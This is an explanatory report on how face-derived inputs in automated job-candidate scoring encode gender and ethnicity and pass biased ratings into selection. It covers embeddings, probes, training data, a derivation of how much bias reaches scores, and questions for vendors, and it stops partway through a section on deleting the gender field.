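# Face embeddings in automated candidate assessment: how gender and ethnicity leak into scores

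## How a candidate's face becomes part of a score

Automated candidate assessment is the use of software to score job applicants. Employers use it mainly to cut a large pool of applicants down to a number that recruiters can interview. Many of these systems use only text from the application form, the résumé and questionnaire answers. Others also use images of the candidate, either from a photograph attached to the résumé or from a recorded interview in which the candidate answers preset questions alone in front of a webcam. Software turns the images into numbers, and a model combines those numbers with the rest of the application. Numbers derived from a face usually carry information about the person's gender and ethnicity, even if no one intended them to.

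*Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2023) divides hiring into four stages: sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. Most of the scores discussed here are used in screening, where a low score can end an application before anyone has met the applicant.

Here, "gender" and "ethnicity" mean the categories in a dataset. Observers usually assigned these by looking at pictures, so they could differ from how the people pictured would describe themselves. FairFace, a collection of more than 100,000 face images that many studies use, has two gender categories and seven ethnic groups. Annotators chose the ethnic label for every face.

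### One application, step by step

Dana, an invented candidate, applies to lead a team at a hotel chain by filling in a form and uploading a photograph. The form supplies Dana's merits, meaning the job-related inputs: education, experience, availability, a recommendation letter, and skill in three languages. The system codes each merit as a number between 0 and 1, for example 0.8 for education and 0.6 for experience.

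A detector finds the face in the photograph, and the software crops the picture around it and scales the crop to a fixed size. The tightness of the crop matters because a loose one also keeps hair, clothing and background. The crop then goes into a pretrained network, which its makers trained for another task, face recognition, and which the vendor reuses unchanged. The network outputs a face embedding, a list of often 128 or 512 numbers that is close to the lists from other pictures of the same person and far from the lists of other people. The numbers have meaning only as a whole pattern, and no single one stands for a feature such as nose width.

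Peña and colleagues built an experimental system along these lines. Their recognition network puts out 2,048 numbers per face, and an extra layer compresses these to 20, so that the face takes up roughly as much room as the merits do. If Dana's system works the same way, it now writes the seven merits and the 20 face numbers one after another, which makes a row of 27. The scoring model, the model that combines all inputs about a candidate into one score, turns that row into a single number. In its simplest form the calculation is a weighted sum:

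score = b + w₁m₁ + … + w₇m₇ + v₁f₁ + … + v₂₀f₂₀

The m's are the merits, the f's are the face numbers, and b, the w's and the v's are constants set during training. Neural networks and random forests (large sets of decision trees whose outputs are averaged) combine the same row of inputs in more complicated ways.

Suppose Dana scores 0.71 and ranks 19th out of 200, and the hotel chain interviews the top 20. If the face terms had been 0.02 lower, Dana might have ranked 27th and missed the cut-off, so even a tiny change in the score can decide who gets an interview.

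A video recording yields thousands of frames, but the scoring model takes one row per candidate. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) describe a common solution in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*. They recorded 511 college students answering six interview questions each, for one to three minutes per question. Software measured facial movements, body motion, voice and words. For each visual and vocal measurement, it computed the median, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and range within each answer, then averaged each statistic over the six answers.

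### How the scoring model learns from past ratings

The constants in Dana's formula come from earlier candidates. For each of them the vendor has a row of inputs and a rating T that somebody gave: a recruiter's mark, or the average of several trained raters, as in the interviews that Booth and colleagues collected. Training searches for the constants that bring the model's outputs as close as possible to those ratings, typically by making the sum of squared differences small:

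minimise (score₁ − T₁)² + (score₂ − T₂)² + … over all past candidates

An input gets its weight only by making the differences in this expression smaller. The expression doesn't account for how well anyone later did the job or why a rater chose a particular mark.

Suppose half of the past candidates were women, men and women had the same distribution of merits, and raters scored women 0.1 lower than men with the same merits. A model given only the merits cannot tell the groups apart. Its best prediction is halfway between the two groups' scores, which is 0.05 below the raters' score for every man and 0.05 above it for every woman. This adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the average squared error. If the model also has the face embedding, and some combination of its numbers separates men from women, the model can add 0.05 for men and subtract 0.05 for women, which removes that part of the error. Training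 finds this combination because it reduces the error, even if the data has no column marked "gender".

If the ratings are unrelated to candidates' faces, the face numbers do little to improve predictions, so their weights should stay small, at least when there is plenty of training data. With few past candidates, the model can fit coincidences, such as three highly rated candidates who happened to look alike.

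*Explaining First Impressions* (2018) examined a public set of short videos rated on whether the viewer would invite the speaker to a job interview. The ratings correlated only weakly with gender (0.069, in favour of women) and with being African-American (−0.068). A correlation of 0.069 accounts for about half a percent of the variation in the ratings. The raters also judged strangers from brief clips rather than structured interviews. *To Trust, or Not to Trust* (2019) looked at video interviews and found that demographic characteristics had a "non-negligible impact" on models of the human ratings, although those characteristics had little correlation with the features relevant to the interview. The size and even the direction of the bias depend on who rated whom, so a buyer cannot assume that a figure from another dataset applies to their own data.

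### The basic terms

Seven terms recur in nearly every study of the subject.

- Biased labels are training scores that rate one group lower than equally qualified members of another. The 0.1 that Dana's imaginary raters took off women is an example. A difference in group averages does not establish bias by itself, since the groups may really differ in what the raters measured.
- A proxy is an input that stands in for gender or ethnicity when the system withholds the attribute itself. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, give the example of a warehouse job: a model that knows applicants' physical strength but not their sex may still favour men. Strength is relevant to lifting boxes, so an input can be a proxy and a legitimate criterion at once.
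- Leakage is the degree to which a classifier can predict gender or ethnicity from an embedding or from a model's internal features. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, predicted gender from 512-number recognition embeddings with 95.8% balanced accuracy, for people whom the classifier had not met in training.
- A probe is the classifier that measures leakage; some papers call it an attacker. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. On the embeddings just mentioned a linear probe reached 65.1%, so anyone who had tried only that one would have badly underestimated the leakage.
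- Balanced accuracy is the share that a classifier gets right in each group, averaged over the groups. In a pool of 90 men and 10 women, a classifier that always answers "man" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is chance level for two groups. For four groups chance is 25%.
- The selection ratio is the selection rate of the less selected group divided by that of the more selected group. If an employer picks 3 of 50 men and 7 of 50 women, the rates are 6% and 14% and the ratio is 0.43. (Some papers, including both by Booth and colleagues, call each group's rate a "selection ratio" and the quotient an "adverse impact ratio".)
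- The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that treats a selection ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantial difference in selection rates between protected groups. When Booth and colleagues picked the top tenth of their interviewees by predicted hireability, they selected women at a rate of 0.11 and men at a rate of 0.08. The ratio was about 0.7, which fails.

### The forms in which a face can enter

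Dana's system used a recognition embedding. Vendors have at least four other ways to use a candidate's face in a score. These differ a lot in how much they reveal about gender and ethnicity, and in how well anyone has measured this.

#### Landmarks and muscle movements

Landmarks are points that software locates on the face, such as the corners of the eyes or the edge of the jaw. *FaceCam* (2026) describes Google's MediaPipe Face Mesh, which finds 468 landmarks and gives each a horizontal position, a vertical position and a relative depth. The older Dlib library finds 68. The Facial Action Coding System catalogues the movements of facial muscles as action units. Raised cheeks are action unit 6 and upturned lip corners are action unit 12, and together they usually mark a smile. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) explains that a detector estimates whether each unit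 is active, or how strongly.

The evidence suggests that these measurements carry information about gender, although people sometimes treat them as a neutral alternative to face recognition because they describe what a face does and not whose it is. Booth and colleagues trained a model to predict gender from the visual features of mock interviews with 262 men and 262 women, who had stated their own gender. The features covered 20 action units, the size of the face in the frame, overall expressivity and body motion. The model reached an AUROC of 0.79, where AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Words alone gave 0.73 and voice alone 0.99. The visual result may overstate what action units would reveal on their own, because face size partly reflects how far someone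 sits from the camera and body motion is not facial.

There is less evidence on leakage from landmarks. Their coordinates preserve the shape of the face, which varies between groups. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) extracted 68 landmarks from 500 male and 500 female faces in each of FairFace's seven groups, clustered them, and linked the low accuracy of gender classifiers on Black faces to differences in facial shape. Clustering does not measure how much gender or ethnicity leaks through landmarks, so a buyer whose vendor uses raw coordinates would have to run a probe to find out.

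#### Emotion scores

An emotion classifier reduces the face to seven or eight numbers, one each for happy, sad, angry and so on. These numbers are wrong more often for some groups than for others, so this form is not necessarily the safest, even though a list this short can hold little information about identity.

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, ran two emotion classifiers on FairFace and sampled about 2,650 of the results, balanced as far as possible across observed race and predicted emotion. They checked by eye which faces were smiling. Among faces that the classifiers had labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, 23.4% of those labelled White were smiling, compared with 33% of Black faces, 35.6% of East Asian faces and 37.7% of Southeast Asian faces. The difference from White faces was not statistically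 significant for Middle Eastern or Latino faces. For neutral expressions, the difference was significant for every group. Among faces with a negative label, 32.7% of White faces had a neutral expression, compared with 51.2% of Black faces.

Commercial services showed a similar pattern years earlier. Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* compared pictures of Black and White professional basketball players. Face++ rated the Black players angrier, even at the same degree of smiling. Microsoft's service rated them more contemptuous when their expression was ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as the smile widened. According to The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, anger scores were on average twice as high for Black faces, and contempt scores three times as high.

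Nobody could reliably infer a person's ethnicity from the gaps in these few emotion scores, so this is not leakage in the strict sense. But a scoring model that rewards "happy" and penalises "angry" would pass the error into the candidate's score, even if the past ratings were perfectly fair. Emotion scores are therefore a separate problem from recognition embeddings, which cause harm mostly through biased labels.

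#### Raw video in an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model takes the video frames as input and develops its own features as it learns to reproduce the ratings, with no separate step that measures the face. It can use skin tone, hair, make-up, clothing and the room behind the candidate.

Ready-made classifiers make it easy to estimate how much information about gender and ethnicity the frames contain. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports the accuracy of the FairFace classifier on images from the dataset of the same name as 94% for gender, 93.7% for race on White faces and 75.4% for race on non-White faces. These figures indicate what a network could extract from a picture, but what a particular scoring network keeps depends on its training, and only a probe on its internal features can determine that.

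#### Frames in a general multimodal model

The newest route is to give frames to a general-purpose model that accepts pictures and text, with an instruction such as "rate this candidate's communication skills from 1 to 10". The model answers in text, and the vendor and buyer might never handle an embedding.

Vision-language models can name gender and ethnicity on request. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several of them on 1,988 FairFace crops, 142 for each combination of race and gender. It focused particularly on diffusion models, which refine a whole answer in several passes instead of writing it word by word. Every answer from every diffusion model was a valid FairFace label, so none of them refused, but this doesn't show that the labels were right. It is even weaker evidence of how the models respond to a prompt that asks for a job rating and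 never mentions gender. Buyers have to test the rating prompt itself to find out whether the ratings shift with the face.

### Checking identity is a different use

Some assessment platforms use the face only to check that the person in the interview is the person who applied. The network turns a reference picture into an embedding, which the system stores as a template. At the interview, the system computes a new embedding and compares it with the template, usually by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The candidate passes if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The system sends nothing about the face to the scoring model.

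The threshold sets a trade-off between the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that pass by mistake, and the true match rate, which is the share of comparisons of the same person that pass. Researchers report verification accuracy as the true match rate at a fixed false match rate, for example one in a thousand.

Identity checks have their own fairness problems, since a false rejection can make a candidate miss the interview. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested general multimodal models on this task and found larger disparities between ethnic groups than between men and women on IJB-C, a standard collection of face images. Most vendors would use a dedicated recognition network, so the gaps in their systems may differ in size. The remedy is to adjust the match threshold and the network, and to have a human who can let a wrongly rejected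 candidate in, rather than to change the weights of a scoring model.

The two uses stay separate only as long as the vendor chooses to keep them separate. A vendor that already holds a template for each candidate could add it to the scoring model's inputs with a few lines of code. A stored template is a face embedding, so it leaks the same information as any other face embedding. Öztürk and colleagues point out that anyone who obtains the templates can infer attributes that the person never disclosed.

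### What to ask a vendor

Product descriptions seldom make clear which form a tool uses, so it is more informative to ask specific questions. In *Does AI Debias Recruitment*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) studied promotional material from HireVue, which had by then dropped AI analysis of video, and from Retorio and myInterview, which offered it. They found claims that the tools assess candidates objectively by removing gender and race, but the algorithms were largely proprietary.

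1. Does a picture of the candidate, or anything that software computes from a picture, reach the scoring model? The second half of the question matters. A vendor can truthfully deny using face recognition and still feed in muscle movements.
2. How many inputs come from the picture, and what are their names? A block of 128 or 512 unnamed numbers is almost certainly an embedding. Sets of 68 or 468 coordinates are landmarks, some 20 named likelihoods are action units, and a short list that includes "angry" is an emotion classifier.
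3. Which network produces these inputs, what did its makers train it to do, and has the vendor retrained it on candidates? Retraining on ratings moves the system towards the end-to-end form, and published leakage figures for the original network no longer apply.
4. Does a general multimodal model take part? If it does, the buyer needs the exact prompt, the model version, and a clear answer on whether the model gets frames or only a transcript.
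5. What else is in the crop? A Bavarian broadcaster found that a change of clothes could alter Retorio's personality assessment of an applicant, as Drage and Mackereth recount. Clothing should have no effect on a system that measures only the face.
6. Whose ratings did the scoring model learn from, and had the raters seen the candidates? If they watched the videos, their marks may include a reaction to faces, even in a product that scores nothing but words.
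7. If there is an identity check, where does the template go afterwards, how long does the vendor keep it, and can the scoring software get at it?
8. Can the vendor score a batch of past candidates twice, the second time with one identical picture in place of everybody's own? If the ranking changes, the picture takes part in the scoring, whatever the answers to the other questions were.

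## Why a network trained to recognise people also encodes gender and ethnicity

The network that turned Dana's photograph into an embedding learned from millions of face pictures, each labelled with the person's identity. Standard recognition training uses no other labels, so the network is never given anyone's gender or ethnicity. The embedding still encodes both, because they help to tell people apart and because, in a dataset that records one gender and one ethnicity for each person, identity determines both.

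### How recognition training works

Training adjusts the network until pictures of the same person have similar embeddings and pictures of different people have dissimilar ones. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, did this with the triplet loss. It takes three pictures at a time: an anchor a, a positive p of the same person, and a negative n of somebody else. The network scales every embedding f(x) to length 1, which puts all of them on the surface of a sphere. The loss for one triplet is

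loss = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

Here ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two embeddings and α is a margin, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2. Suppose the squared distance is 0.5 between two pictures of Dana and 0.6 between the first of them and a picture of a stranger. The loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, so training moves Dana's two embeddings closer together and the stranger's further away. If the stranger's picture were at 0.9 instead, the loss would be zero and the triplet would not change the network.

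Most random triplets are like the second case. Schroff and colleagues therefore searched batches of about 1,800 pictures for strangers who were still inside the margin. They trained the network on 100 to 200 million pictures of about 8 million people, and each embedding had 128 numbers.

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, compare each picture with a set of centres instead of with two other pictures. There is one centre for every person in the training data, and the network learns the centres along with everything else. The loss for one picture is

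loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

θ_y is the angle between the embedding and the right person's centre, and the sum runs over the angles θ_j to everybody else's. Without m, the fraction would be the probability that the network assigns to the right person, as in any classifier. The margin m adds 0.5 radians, about 29°, to the angle with the right centre, so the network has to move the picture much closer to that centre to get the same low loss. The constant s, set to 64, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in angle. In training, the typical angle to the right centre fell from about 90° to about 30°. Afterwards the developers discard the centres and keep the part that produces the 512-number embedding, which also works for people who were not in the training data.

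Neither formula contains gender or ethnicity. Neither has a term that would discourage the network from encoding them, either.

### Features that separate people also separate groups

Both losses reward features that differ between people and stay the same across pictures of one person. A feature that tracks gender does both well. If half the people in the data are women, two people picked at random differ in gender half the time, so the feature helps tell apart half of all pairs. A feature that tracks smiling also varies between people, but it varies just as much between pictures of the same person, which the losses penalise.

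Once the network can tell men from women, the remaining confusions are mostly between people of the same gender, so it has to learn finer features to tell them apart. Nothing in training pushes it to undo the coarse separation. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) note in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* that demographic information is so useful for recognition that methods which remove it often lower verification accuracy. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) gives related evidence from a network trained on facial attributes as well as identities. Learning attributes relevant to identity made the network's embeddings better at telling people apart, and unlearning irrelevant ones improved them further.

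Recognition networks seem to lose information about gender as they train, rather than build it up. In *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019) estimated how much information two recognition networks held about sex, age and yaw, the angle by which the head is turned to the side. All three amounts fell during training. Yaw fell fastest, and the final layer held more information about age and sex than about yaw. The photograph contains all of this information from the start, and training seems to discard less of what describes the person than of what describes the particular shot. The sex and age values came from another network's predictions, so any errors in those predictions carry over into the estimates.

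### The argument from identity to attribute

Öztürk and colleagues give the second reason, which does not depend on an experiment. Let Y be the person, C the person's recorded gender or ethnicity, and R the embedding.

1. Each person in the dataset has one recorded label, so the person determines the label: C = g(Y), where g is just a lookup table.
2. A perfect recognition embedding determines the person: Y = h(R).
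3. Therefore the embedding determines the label: C = g(h(R)).

The conditional entropy H(C | R), the uncertainty about the label C that remains once the embedding R is known, is zero. If the embedding were independent of the label, H(C | R) would equal H(C), which is above zero whenever the data has at least two groups, so the embedding cannot be independent of the label. The argument works for any architecture, loss or training set, and it limits what any removal method can achieve.

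This argument is weaker than it may seem, because g and h can be arbitrarily complicated. If each person in a dataset were labelled by a coin toss, all three steps would still hold, and the embedding would determine the label. But no classifier could predict a new person's label better than chance, because the toss has nothing to do with the face. A scoring model is used on new people, so the argument alone doesn't show that it could find their gender, let alone with a simple weighted sum. (The linear probe of Öztürk and colleagues did far worse than their nonlinear one.) Gender differs from the coin toss because it is visible in faces, which is the first reason again.

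The premises are also idealised. Real embeddings sometimes fail to distinguish two people, and then they may not determine the label with certainty. Labels can be inconsistent too. Linghu and colleagues found that a few people in Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a standard test set with four ethnic groups, appeared under more than one ethnicity.

### Where men and women lie in the embedding space

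Any arrangement of people would satisfy the triplet loss as long as different people are far enough apart, so men and women could be thoroughly mixed. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, checked whether men and women are mixed in practice. They used five trained models (a FaceNet, two ArcFace networks and two relatives of ArcFace) and about 30 pictures of each of 1,965 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures labelled with 40 yes/no attributes such as "male", "smiling" and "eyeglasses".

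For each attribute, they kept at most one picture per person, so that all distances were between different people, and drew equal numbers with and without the attribute. They then compared the distances between people who shared the attribute value with the distances between people who differed in it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of same-gender pairs were closer than some distance and only 10% of mixed pairs were, the gap at that distance would be 0.2. A statistic of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap at all.

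The two distributions differed for a large majority of the attributes, at a significance level of 0.001. When Leroy and colleagues flattened the FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings to two dimensions, pictures of men and women fell into clearly separate regions. Such projections distort distances, so the statistics are a better guide, and they were all well below 1. No attribute formed distinct clusters the way pictures of one person do. Many men's embeddings are as far from each other as from a woman's. Gender can still be predicted very accurately, because a classifier needs only a boundary between the groups, not a gap, and a small difference in each of 512 numbers can add up to a reliable signal.

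Their data also support the first reason directly. They measured how much each attribute varied among pictures of the same person, and found that "male" hardly varied while "smiling" varied a lot. The less an attribute varied, the more it shaped the distances between people, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.66 in the five models.

FaceNet depended more on the attributes than ArcFace did, although the attributes ranked in a similar order for both. ArcFace's loss function may not be the reason, because the networks also differed in architecture and training data (3.3 million pictures for FaceNet and 5.2 million for ArcFace). FaceNet was also the weaker recogniser, with 98.5% accuracy on an easy benchmark where the larger ArcFace network reached 99.9%. A buyer shouldn't treat ArcFace as a safeguard, because Öztürk and colleagues used embeddings from an ArcFace network when they predicted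 gender so accurately.

Hill, Parde and colleagues had already found this pattern in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (2018). They used laser scans of 70 male and 70 female heads so that they could control everything else in the picture. They rendered each head from five viewpoints under two kinds of lighting, then ran the 1,400 images through a network trained on 5.7 million ordinary photographs. The embeddings formed a hierarchy. They divided roughly by gender, then into clusters for individual people, then by lighting, and within each lighting condition they were arranged by viewpoint. A linear probe identified gender correctly in 98% of the images.

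They then morphed each head towards the average face, which weakens its distinctive features. When those features were weak enough, the network put different people into the same cluster, but each of these mixed clusters still contained only one gender. So gender remained in the embedding after much of the identity information was gone, which does not follow from the argument from identity.

CelebA has no ethnicity labels, so evidence on ethnicity has to come from other data. *SensitiveLoss* (2020) shows a two-dimensional projection of face embeddings from a ResNet-50 (a common network architecture) trained only to recognise people. The faces form three clusters that correspond closely to ethnicity.

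### Balanced training data does not remove the encoding

Many common training sets consist largely of White celebrities, but a vendor may say that it trained its network on a balanced set instead. The evidence is fairly clear that balancing doesn't stop a network from encoding ethnicity. In *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022) trained the same ArcFace network on 16 different mixtures of faces. Fifteen mixtures came from BUPT-BalancedFace, which has 7,000 people in each of four groups labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. The sixteenth was MS1MV3, a larger collection that is 76% Caucasian. They tested every network on RFW and computed the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the spread between group averages with the spread within groups. Randomly shuffled group labels would give a value of about 1.

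| Training pictures | Index for the four ethnic groups |
|---|---|
| All four groups, balanced (1.25 million pictures) | 293.5 |
| MS1MV3, 76% Caucasian (about 5 million pictures) | 199.5 |
| Three of the four groups | 329.1 to 863.0 |
| Two of the four groups | 567.2 to 1,250.0 |
| One group only | 1,042.1 to 1,418.3 |

The network trained on the balanced collection still grouped faces by ethnicity, and more strongly than the one trained on the unbalanced collection, MS1MV3. MS1MV3 is about four times as large, so the comparison doesn't show that imbalance reduces this grouping. But balance might not reduce it either, because it makes ethnicity more useful for telling people apart. With four equal groups, 75% of random pairs of people differ in ethnicity, compared with about 39% in MS1MV3.

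Leaving groups out of the training data makes the encoding stronger. When Kolla and Savadamuthu trained only on African and Indian faces, the index for Asian against Caucasian faces was 1,263. When they trained on Asian and Caucasian faces, it fell to 25. The index for African against Indian faces was likewise 1,436 when the network had not been trained on those groups and 611 when it had. A plausible explanation is that a network never trained to tell members of a group apart represents them mainly by what they have in common. Buyers therefore have good reason to want every group in the training data, although this weakens the encoding without removing it.

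A different measurement leads to the same conclusion. *DenseFace* (2026) reports tests of another network trained on the balanced BUPT pictures, using CosFace, a loss closely related to ArcFace. At the embedding similarity threshold where one in 1,000 pairs of Caucasian strangers passed as the same person, about 6 in 1,000 African pairs and 4 in 1,000 Indian pairs passed. If the embeddings were independent of ethnicity, comparable pairs of strangers would pass at the same rate in every group.

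A vendor can truthfully report similar recognition accuracy for every ethnic group while the embedding still reveals who belongs to which group. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) compared networks trained on 89 mixtures of the four BUPT groups, all with the same number of people and pictures. Accuracy was more even across groups with 30% African faces than with 25% of each group (the variance of the four accuracies was 8.2 instead of 13.5). Training on African faces alone also gave more even accuracy than balanced training, but of the networks trained on a single group, this one kept the ethnic groups most distinct.

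There is less evidence on gender, because BUPT-BalancedFace balances only ethnicity. Kolla and Savadamuthu found that the Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces each split into two sub-clusters, which matched predicted gender when they checked the network trained on MS1MV3. Balancing men and women seems unlikely to prevent this, since gender distinguishes the most pairs of people when the split is even.

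## How readable gender or ethnicity becomes a biased score

An embedding that reveals gender biases a score only when the past ratings were biased or when the other inputs miss something that differs between groups. If the ratings were biased, the share of the raters' bias that reaches the scores can be calculated exactly, and it equals the share of the variance in gender that the embedding explains.

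### The derivation

Suppose raters judge merit correctly and then take a fixed penalty d off every woman. Write M for merit, and let G be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The past rating is

T = M − dG

The scoring model gets M and the face embedding F, but not G. We assume for now that merit is unrelated to both gender and the face. The same algebra covers ethnicity if G is 1 for the penalised group and 0 for everybody else.

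1. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average rating of all candidates with the same inputs, a standard result that *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) also starts from. So, with enough data, score = E[T | M, F].
2. M is one of the inputs and d is a constant, so score = M − d·E[G | M, F].
3. G is either 0 or 1, so its average is a probability. Merit carries no information about gender here, which leaves only the face: score = M − d·p, where p is the probability that a person with this face is a woman.
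4. Men and women have the same average merit, so it cancels out of the gap between their average scores: gap = d·(average p among women − average p among men).
5. Let π be the share of women. The average of p over everybody is π. The average of pG equals the average of p², because G averages p among people with the same face. So the average p is E[p²]/π among women and (π − E[p²])/(1 − π) among men.
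6. Subtracting gives (E[p²] − π²) / (π(1 − π)). The numerator is the variance of p and the denominator is the variance of G. Their ratio is R², the share of the variance in gender that the embedding explains.

The gap is therefore d·R². If the face predicts a person's gender perfectly, R² is 1 and the gap equals the full penalty, d. If the face carries no information about gender, R² is 0 and everyone loses the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

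Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, prove a similar result for any kind of embedding. They compare a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of the same application. The difference in score is the average penalty times the change in the predicted probability that the applicant is a man, plus any difference the model would show with unbiased labels. If the two versions differ only in the face, with a random man's in one and a random woman's in the other, the change in probability is again R². For text embeddings of applications to a master's program, they estimated the change in probability at 0.91, so a model would reproduce nearly all of a bias in the labels.

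Both results assume that the penalty depends only on the group. Real raters may react to darker skin or a particular look, and so treat two members of the same recorded group differently. An embedding can then predict the penalty directly, and R² for the recorded category may understate how much of the penalty reaches the score.

### From probe accuracy to the share passed on

Studies of leakage usually report accuracy rather than R². The conversion is easy in one case. Suppose there are as many men as women, and the face gives a readout with only two values, "probably a woman" and "probably a man", which is right with probability a for both groups. Suppose it is also calibrated, meaning that the model treats it as exactly as reliable as it is. Then p is either a or 1 − a, the variance of p is (a − ½)², and the variance of G is ¼. So

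R² = (2a − 1)²

A readout that is 90% accurate passes on 64% of the penalty, and one that is 75% accurate passes on 25%. Öztürk and colleagues reached 95.8% accuracy with their nonlinear probe, which would correspond to passing on 84%.

These figures are minimums for an ideal model. A real embedding gives graded probabilities, with some faces near certainty and others close to 50%, which raises R² for the same accuracy a, up to a maximum of 2a − 1. If the best possible readout is right 90% of the time, between 64% and 80% of the penalty reaches the score. At 75% accuracy, between 25% and 50% does.

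How much of the penalty is passed on also depends on the type of scoring model. A weighted sum can use only the information a linear probe could find, and on the embeddings that Öztürk and colleagues tested, the linear probe reached 65.1% accuracy. At that level, a weighted sum would pass on about a tenth of the penalty, while a neural network trained on enough candidates could pass on most of it. A buyer assessing the risk should therefore use a probe at least as flexible as the scoring model.

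The error measure a vendor uses in training also changes the score gap. Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Multimodal AI*, trained their scoring networks on absolute error, for which the best prediction is the median rating instead of the average. If the ratings contain no other noise, the median includes the full penalty for everyone whose face is more likely a woman's, and none for everyone else. The gap is then d(2a − 1), which is 80% of the penalty when gender can be read with 90% accuracy and 50% when it can be read with 75% accuracy. If the noise is large compared with the penalty, these figures move back towards 64% and 25%.

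Group averages don't show how the penalty varies within each gender. With d = 0.5 and a 90% readout, the model subtracts 0.45 from the score of everyone it classifies as a woman and 0.05 from the score of everyone it classifies as a man. It misclassifies one man in ten as a woman, so he loses 0.45, as most women do, although the raters never penalised him.

### From scores to selection

Suppose merit follows a standard normal distribution among both men and women, so one unit is one standard deviation. Half the applicants are women, the raters' penalty is 0.5, and the employer interviews the top 20% by score.

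If the model has a gender field, it reproduces the penalty in full. A cut-off score of 0.618 lets 20% of all applicants through. Men need merit above 0.618 to pass, which 26.8% of them have, while women need merit above 1.118, which 13.2% of them have.

If the model classifies gender with 90% accuracy, candidates it classifies as men need merit above about 0.66 to pass, and those it classifies as women need about 1.06. The lower threshold passes 25.5% of the candidates who face it, and the higher one passes 14.5%. Nine in ten men face the lower threshold, so the pass rate for men is 0.9 × 25.5% + 0.1 × 14.5% = 24.4%. For women the weights are reversed, so the rate is 15.6%.

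| What the model has besides merit | Share of penalty passed on | Selection rate, men | Selection rate, women | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.00 |
| Face, 75% readout | 25% | 21.7% | 18.3% | 0.84 |
| Face, 90% readout | 64% | 24.4% | 15.6% | 0.64 |
| Gender field | 100% | 26.8% | 13.2% | 0.49 |

In this example, a system that reads gender correctly 75% of the time passes the four-fifths rule, even though men and women are equally good and the raters' bias causes the whole difference in selection rates. The ratio of selection rates drops below 0.8 once the readout's accuracy reaches about 78%. So a ratio above 0.8 doesn't show that a system ignores gender.

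The ratio also depends on what share of applicants the employer picks. With the same 75% readout and the same applicants, it is 0.80 if the employer interviews the top 10% and 0.77 if the employer interviews the top 5%. A vendor's ratio for a lenient cut-off is therefore a poor guide to the ratio for a strict one.

The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) partly allows for this, since smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant. But a difference like 21.7% against 18.3% would need roughly 1,000 men and 1,000 women to reach the usual 5% significance level, and many employers never have that many applicants for one job. The rule may not last. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main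 federal law against employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), although this would not change Title VII itself.

An employer is unlikely to notice the bias from the quality of the people selected. If the model used merit alone, their average merit would be 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. With the gender field it is 1.36, because the women who lose their places and the men who replace them are all fairly close to the cut-off. A larger bias does more visible damage. When Isley and colleagues added a five-point gap between men and women to admission scores that run from 4 to 20, the share of women in the model's top 20% fell to practically zero, and that group's average true score also fell.

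Ordinary validation, which tests against past ratings, can favour the biased model. In the example, adding the 90% readout cuts the mean squared error against past ratings from 0.0625 to 0.0225 but raises the error against true merit from 0.0625 to 0.1025. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove a general version in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. If the predictions that use an extra input are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the truth among people who are alike on all the other inputs, then a model without that input predicts the truth at least as well. This holds however much the input helps predict a biased label. A vendor's report that the face "improves accuracy" is therefore weak evidence that it helps predict merit if accuracy was measured against past ratings.

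### Why deleting the gender field does little

Without the gender field, the best prediction is an average over the possible genders, weighted by how likely each one is:

E[T | M, F] = E[T | M, F, woman]·p + E[T | M, F, man]·(1 − p)

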